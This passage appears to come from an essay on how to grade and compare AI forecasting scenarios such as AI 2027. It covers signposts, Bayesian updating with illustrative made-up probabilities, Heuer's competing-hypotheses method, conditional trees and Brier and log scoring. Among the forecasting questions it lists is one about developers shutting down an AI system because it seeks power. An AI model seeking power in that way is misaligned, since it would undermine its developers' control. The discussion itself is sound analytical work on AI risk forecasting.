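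The scorecard leaves out one claim that was behind schedule. Aschenbrenner had sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year, and the highest estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. The scorecard's owner explains that this claim doesn't deserve to count as a win, but leaving it out also means the essay has one recorded miss instead of two. The tally has only four verdicts, so a fifth would change it considerably.

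*What 2026 Looks Like* has the weakest grading of the three, although it is potentially the most informative test. Its predictions reach up to five years ahead, while the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027* reached less than nine months ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that someone who missed the publication date of *What 2026 Looks Like* could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the previous four years. But he was introducing Kokotajlo's next scenario, which he had helped to write, and an overall impression can hide individual misses. Kokotajlo has acknowledged one, that AI propaganda had been less effective than he feared. Newman at first counted this admission against *AI 2027*, a mistake that a list of each scenario's claims would have prevented.

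The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave the most hostile verdict, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science", and took a change in Kokotajlo's forecast as proof that the scenario had failed. He wrote that even Kokotajlo now agreed that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. But an author's current opinion is a weaker test of a scenario than checking its predictions, and by April 2026 Kokotajlo's forecast had moved back towards earlier dates.

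Marcus also argued that the future was very unlikely to go exactly as *AI 2027* describes, but this is true of any detailed story. In his original review, *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he made the better objection that the work contains no serious analysis of alternative scenarios. He also accepted its prediction of unreliable AI agents in 2025 in that review, so his criticism is no weaker when the prediction comes true.

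### What a fair grading needs

A fair grading starts with a complete list of the scenario's claims in their original wording and a rule for what counts as a hit. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, comes close to this in grading its own yearly predictions. Each prediction specifies an event or threshold and a deadline. The editors never change the wording, and they publish a reason for every verdict. They graded ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits, so the editors rightly advise readers to be suspicious of partial hits.

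It also needs a grader who has no stake in the result. The AI Futures Project is unusually open about its errors, but it still overlooked some. One reader said that companies in 2025 seemed to release their best coding models within about a month, whereas he had understood the story to say that OpenBrain keeps a powerful one to itself for much longer. One of the graders agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. Another reader thought the verdict on biological weapons was too generous. The project had counted the scenario as successful there because OpenAI and Anthropic raised their official risk levels, but Anthropic had only said it could not rule out the higher level.

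Outside graders have stakes too, and their grades are not always independent of the project's. The Hamburg tracker uses the project's grading as one of its reference points. Another reader posted a grade of 70% from the chatbot GPT-5.4 Pro, which had started from the project's 65% and adjusted it slightly. It would be better for two people to grade the list separately, without seeing the project's verdicts, and publish how often they disagreed.

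The grader then has to compare the scenario with a simple method, which for a benchmark could be a forecast of no change or a continuation of last year's trend. On SWE-bench Verified, a forecast of no change was much more accurate than *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* predicted OpenAI's revenue to within about 10%, while the forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted only about half of the leading companies' combined revenue. The two figures measure different things, but *AI 2027* probably deserves some credit for its revenue forecast. It deserves none for describing how companies train a model to follow written principles, because the project admits this was already true when the scenario was published.

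Rival accounts should be graded in the same way. *Checking in on AI-2027* looked for benchmark predictions from someone who expected slower progress, to compare with AI 2027's, but found none. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* can partly fill this gap. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, so the actual scores give some evidence about who is right. But high scores would not count against someone who expects human-level AI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

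Some sceptics have now made predictions that a grader could compare with those of *AI 2027*. Marcus has written that AGI will not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that nobody will be making a video game of 2025 quality in a single month by July 2027, and that AI will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers by the end of that year. It also predicts that language models will still be "very stupid", which would need a much clearer definition to be graded. One of the writers of *AI 2027* replied that he agreed with most of the list as a median forecast, and that *AI 2027* had been faster than about 80% of the futures he thought possible. He could therefore also claim credit for most of these predictions if they come true.

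## Tests that can tell scenarios apart

Grading predictions afterwards can't settle a dispute if both sides expected the same events. The two sides can instead agree in advance on signposts, which are observable events or thresholds meant to show which scenario is unfolding. They write down how probable each signpost is under every scenario, and keep the ones whose probability differs between scenarios.

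Suppose a team has three scenarios for AI up to the end of 2030. In the fast one, AI agents do nearly all the work of AI research. In the gradual one, AI keeps improving at about today's rate, but people still direct the research. In the stalled one, the best systems of 2030 are hardly better than those of 2027. The team gives these scenarios probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and considers three signposts for the end of 2027:

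- **Daily use.** A particular annual survey finds that most professional programmers use AI agents every day.
- **Independent research.** Outside evaluators confirm that an AI system has completed, without human help, a machine-learning project that would take a team of experts three months.
- **New tasks.** An AI system completes 60% of a secret set of tasks, of which the best systems of 2026 completed 20%.

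The table uses made-up probabilities. Each group of three figures is in the order fast, gradual, stalled.

| Signpost | Chance under each scenario | Scenario probabilities if it happens | Scenario probabilities if it does not | Uncertainty removed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily use | 90%, 80%, 60% | 34%, 51%, 15% | 14%, 48%, 38% | 3% |
| Independent research | 60%, 10%, 2% | 77%, 21%, 2% | 16%, 59%, 26% | 16% |
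| New tasks | 90%, 70%, 10% | 42%, 55%, 3% | 8%, 42%, 50% | 18% |

Bayes' rule gives the scenario probabilities. For example, the total probability of independent research is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.234. The fast scenario contributes 0.18 of that, or 77%.

The last column measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one scenario is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Daily use scores badly because it will probably happen and would then barely change the scenarios' probabilities. If it didn't happen, which the team gives only a 21% chance, the stalled scenario would become almost twice as probable.

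The other two signposts work well together because the one for independent research mainly separates the fast scenario from the rest, while the one for new tasks mainly separates the stalled scenario. If the new-tasks signpost happened and the research one didn't, the probability of the gradual scenario would rise to about 71%, assuming the two signposts are statistically independent within each scenario.

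A team can sometimes improve a weak signpost by making it more specific. In the Dutch murder case, the blood on the husband's clothes fitted both accounts, but van Koppen and Mackor point out that its exact position or amount might have fitted only one. Similarly, programmers may use agents every day in all three futures, but the share of code that companies release without anyone reading it could differ much more.

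### The Centre's drivers as signposts

The Centre for Future Generations chose its nine drivers to describe different worlds. They already have definitions and thresholds, so they could serve as signposts, but an outside observer can't always tell whether a threshold has been crossed. The table gives seven of the drivers a deadline of the end of 2028, again with made-up probabilities.

| Signpost | Fast | Gradual | Stalled | Would it discriminate? |
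|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful agents | 95% | 75% | 30% | Yes, between stalled and the others |
| AI can triple the speed of AI research | 80% | 10% | 1% | Very well, if anyone could observe it |
| One developer is a year ahead | 30% | 5% | 2% | Yes if it happens, but it probably won't |
| The US leads China by less than a year | 75% | 85% | 90% | Hardly |
| Open model trained with over 10²⁷ operations | 85% | 85% | 75% | Hardly |
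| Rival US and Chinese projects of over $10 billion | 60% | 35% | 10% | Somewhat, although fear alone could cause them |
| Binding agreement among 20 countries | 5% | 3% | 1% | Hardly, since it mainly suggests a fourth scenario |

The research speedup is the best of these in theory but one of the worst in practice, because estimates of how much AI already speeds up programming range from almost nothing to a factor of four, and the Centre's definition also covers a speedup that a developer could achieve but chooses not to use. The independent-research signpost is a rough substitute that outsiders can check. The signpost for useful agents also needs better wording. The Centre requires roughly human-level results on "all relevant benchmarks" for agents and names two, GAIA and WebArena, so a team would have to set the full list and the passing scores in advance.

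The remaining two drivers, guardrails and alignment, are even harder to observe. The Centre defines large-scale misuse as more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or a change of over 3% in an election result. A year without misuse on that scale doesn't show that the guardrails work, because perhaps nobody tried to get past them. Scalable alignment has to hold where humans can no longer give accurate feedback, so it isn't clear what test would convince them that a system is aligned.

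Some of the drivers that the Centre left out might make better signposts. It dropped job losses and the number of users because they are effects of other drivers, but effects are often what outsiders can see. The Centre's threshold for users, a billion people a week, is fairly easy to check but would fit all three scenarios. Its threshold for job losses is American unemployment at least five percentage points higher than it would have been without AI. That would separate the scenarios better, but economists would argue for years about what unemployment would have been without AI. A narrower measure, such as vacancies for junior programmers compared with those for other office jobs, could give an answer sooner.

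### The diagnosticity table

Intelligence analysts have long used a similar table. Heuer (1999), *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, is the CIA's public edition of work that Richards Heuer wrote for the agency's internal use between 1978 and 1986. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst takes one row at a time and marks whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis.

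Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well has no diagnostic value. Heuer compares it to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but is little help in working out which illness it is. His main example is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Among the evidence he invents for this example, Saddam Hussein's public statement is worthless because he might say the same thing whatever he planned. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic because they are more likely if Iraq is preparing an attack.

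The analyst deletes the rows with no diagnostic value and tries to disprove hypotheses instead of confirming them. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is usually the most probable. She then checks whether her conclusion depends on a few doubtful items, reports on all the hypotheses, and lists future events that would change her mind. Listing them in advance makes them harder to explain away later. For example, the owner of the scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, who judged its prediction about open models wrong, will change the verdict back to "open" if those models fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row.

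The method is popular, but experiments have not shown that it makes analysts more accurate. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a study of 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, half of them randomly chosen for training in the method. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's size and how common 12 characteristics, such as a language, were in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the man most likely belonged to the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%, although the Dengo tribe was larger.

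| What the analysts did | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier judgements | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The totals differ because some untrained analysts left too little material to judge. Training made analysts pay more attention to diagnostic evidence, but it did not make them better at finding the right tribe, and neither group did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), a separate analysis of the same experiment, found that the trained group's probabilities were less coherent and marginally less accurate. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski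 and Mandel, 2020) cites a 2019 experiment by Whitesmith in which the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence.

Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the method by relying solely on inconsistent evidence. A defender could cite this in the method's favor, but the analysts had just had half a day of instruction, and the task was much tidier than real intelligence work. If people can't apply the method under those conditions, a scenario team probably won't either.

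The failure seems to come more from how the method combines evidence than from the table. Marking evidence "consistent" or "inconsistent" discards the difference between a 90% chance and a 60% chance, and counting the marks leaves out how probable each hypothesis was to begin with. Heuer himself suggested that analysts could sometimes fill the cells with probabilities instead. A scenario team should always do this, write its starting probabilities above the columns, and multiply the probabilities in a spreadsheet.

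### Conditional trees

The most discussed signposts are not necessarily the most informative. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find better ones. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a world population below 5,000. Each interviewee named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate. Interviewees usually did this for three successive dates, each time assuming that the earlier events had happened. The result is a tree of events with a probability on each branch.

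The researchers turned these events into 75 precisely worded questions and ranked them by their value of information. A question's value of information is how far a forecaster expects the answer to move her estimate, given how likely each answer is. A question about an event that would make her ten times as worried has little value if she is almost sure the event won't happen. They express the value as a percentage of the maximum, as in the last column of the first table, so a question whose answer would settle the matter scores 100%.

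| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, does AI kill over a million people, with no effective global response? | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, do AI systems keep many people from their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs? | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Does revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| By 2050, do developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power? | 1.6% | 3.0% |
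| By 2070, is there still no AI that is both highly capable and apparently aligned? | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Does AI pass the test in a famous bet about the Turing test before 2030? | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The last question was already popular on forecasting sites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews nine times as informative, on average, as the popular ones. But even the question they found most informative would remove only about 6% of their uncertainty, so no single question is likely to settle a dispute about 2100.

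The experts learned most from questions about whether developers could align advanced AI, while the superforecasters cared more about evidence of concrete harm. But only four to eight people answered each question, so one person's strong opinion could push a question near the top. All the superforecasters were sceptical about extinction and the experts were worried about it, so the study can't show whether the groups differed because of their views on AI or their experience of forecasting.

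Seven of the superforecasters also judged all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to four of the best questions. This avoids double counting when several signposts have a common cause. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.94%. It would be about 11 times as high if all four warnings came true and about a third as high if none did. However, the number of combinations doubles with each added signpost, so forecasters would have to judge 1,024 combinations for ten signposts.

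The value of information measures how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually do. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the first questions resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast the extinction question, four of the signposts, and pairs of questions that link each of those signposts to extinction.

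### Clusters of questions

Scenario planners can also start with their stories and then turn to forecasts. In a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed writing clusters of questions that give "early, forecastable indications" of which future is emerging. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* explains that a planner with many scenarios can find it too hard to prepare for them all, while forecasts become less accurate the further ahead people try to predict. A cluster lets forecasters work on the next year or two, where they are most reliable, and connects their answers to a story about 2030.

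*Future Indices*, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington published the same year, develops a similar idea. It breaks a large question into trends, chooses measurable indicators for each trend, and combines crowd forecasts of those indicators into an index of where the world is heading.

A cluster of questions protects the team against accidents that affect only one of them. For example, the evaluators in the independent-research signpost might run out of money and report no result, and the team would learn nothing from that question. If the team had also asked how many human researchers the leading AI companies will employ, and how much of their computing budget will go to experiments that AI agents design, it would still have some evidence about the fast scenario.

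Forecasts of a signpost can also give the team an earlier warning than the signpost itself. The team starts with a 23% chance that the independent-research signpost will happen. Suppose a good group of forecasters raises this to 50% in mid-2027, six months before the deadline. The fast scenario would have a 77% probability if the signpost happened and 16% if it didn't, so its probability is now about 46%, halfway between the two. The calculation assumes that whatever changed the forecasters' minds affects the scenarios only through this signpost.

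### Scoring the probabilities

When a deadline passes, the team can score the probabilities it wrote down using the Brier score, which is based on squared error, or the logarithmic rule, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened and drops the minus sign. Lower is better under both. The table scores each scenario's probabilities on independent research as a forecast.

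| Scenario | Chance it gave | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Gradual | 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Stalled | 2% | 0.96 | 3.91 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 60% chance and says so can expect a Brier score of 0.24. If she says 100% instead, she can expect a worse score of 0.40.

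Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.9998. Their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2, and a forecaster who had said 0% would have an infinite log score. The log score is harsh, but it suits comparing scenarios. If the research signpost happens, the log scores of the fast and gradual scenarios differ by 1.79, the natural logarithm of their likelihood ratio, 6. The team can add up log scores over many signposts to get the combined weight of the evidence, as long as each probability takes the earlier outcomes into account.

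Neither rule can score a narrative that has no probabilities. *AI 2027* put the best SWE-bench Verified score at 85% by mid-2025 without giving a probability. If a grader treats that prediction as certain, the miss gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. If she treats it as 55% likely, the score is 0.30. The author has to supply the probability, because otherwise the grader is inventing part of the forecast she is scoring.

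A scenario's author has to attach probabilities to separate, dated parts of the story, because one probability for the whole would not help. A detailed story given a 0.1% chance gets an almost perfect Brier score if it doesn't come true, but so would an absurd story given the same chance. The early parts are also the only ones that can be scored while the ending is still in the future. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) surveyed experts about research priorities, and the experts ranked the validation of such partly unresolved forecasts near the top.

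### Disagreement about the probabilities

The method depends on probabilities that experts may dispute. Suppose a second team accepts the three scenarios and their starting probabilities, but thinks the signpost, independent research, has a 40% chance of happening in the gradual scenario and a 10% chance in the stalled one. If it happens, this team puts the fast scenario at 45%, while the first team puts it at 77%.

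McCaslin and colleagues found that superforecasters and experts disagreed about how much one event should change their estimates of the probability of extinction. If AI systems kept many people from their money, elections or jobs by 2030, the superforecasters would multiply their estimate by 13 on average, and the experts by 1.9. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because the experts started at about 17%, and 13 times that would exceed 100%. But the superforecasters, who started at about 0.25%, would also be learning something the experts thought they already knew.

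Writing the numbers down at least shows where people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, suggests taking someone else's breakdown of a problem and filling in your own probabilities. If the two teams did this, they might find that they agree about the fast scenario and differ only on what AI could do in a gradual one. They could then add a signpost about AI's abilities in the gradual scenario, or publish both sets of results.

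### Signposts that come too late

The superforecasters' most informative question was about AI killing more than a million people. A government that waited for this signpost would have strong evidence, but too late to prevent the catastrophe. One of the drivers the Centre for Future Generations left out poses a similar problem. If AI went from half-automating AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, there would be little left to decide by the time anyone confirmed it.

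Strong signposts tend to come late because scenarios that share an opening differ most near their endings. A government can deal with this by tying different actions to different levels of evidence. It could hire evaluators and draft emergency laws when the probability of the fast scenario reaches 40%, since those steps are cheap and easy to reverse, and restrict the largest training runs only at a much higher probability. It also has to compare the date of each signpost with the time needed to respond. If a new inspection agency takes two years to set up, a government that waits for a signpost at the end of 2027 won't have the agency ready for events in 2028.

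### When the measure fails

A measure can also become unreliable just as it starts to matter. In May 2026, METR estimated the Mythos preview's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at 16 hours or more. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also described figures it published in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

Suppose the team had chosen a time horizon of a working month, about 167 hours, as a signpost for the end of 2027. Its probability might differ greatly between the fast and gradual scenarios. But if the only reliable result is "more than 16 hours", that result was likely under both scenarios, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. Evaluators can write longer tasks, but skilled people must then spend weeks on each one to measure how long it takes.

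The team should therefore name a second measure in advance, and agree to count a signpost as unresolved if nobody can measure it. Recording it as not having happened would make the fast scenario seem less likely for no good reason.

Secrecy causes a similar problem. In 1998, American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer advises asking whether evidence would be visible if the hypothesis were true. An AI company might keep its best research system secret. If outsiders had only a 50% chance of learning of a success in independent research, the chances of seeing the signpost would fall to 30%, 5% and 1%. A confirmed success would be as informative as before, because the ratios between these chances are unchanged. But if outsiders saw nothing, the probability of the fast scenario would fall only from 30% to 24%,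 instead of to 16%.

### A place for unlisted outcomes

The three scenarios don't cover every possible outcome. Governments might ban the largest training runs, or a war might destroy the factories that make advanced chips. If the table has no column for such outcomes, the calculation divides 100% of the probability among the three scenarios, however badly they all fit the evidence.

Suppose that in 2027 the United States and China jointly halt all large training runs, and each of the three scenarios had given this a 1% chance. The likelihood ratios between them are all 1, so the probabilities in the table stay at 30%, 50% and 20%, even though the halt would be one of the most important events in the history of AI.

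The team could have given 10% to "something else" and reduced the three scenarios to 27%, 45% and 18%. If it had also given the halt a 20% chance under "something else", the halt would have raised the probability of "something else" from 10% to 69%. The 20% is little more than a guess, because "something else" contains many different futures. But with any figure well above 1%, the team would have learned from the halt that its set of scenarios was probably wrong.

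Heuer's method includes a step for adding and rewording hypotheses, and the team should use it at this point to add a scenario about the halt. The team will then need new signposts, such as whether inspectors can enter data centres, because those that separated fast progress from gradual progress may not help predict whether the agreement will last.
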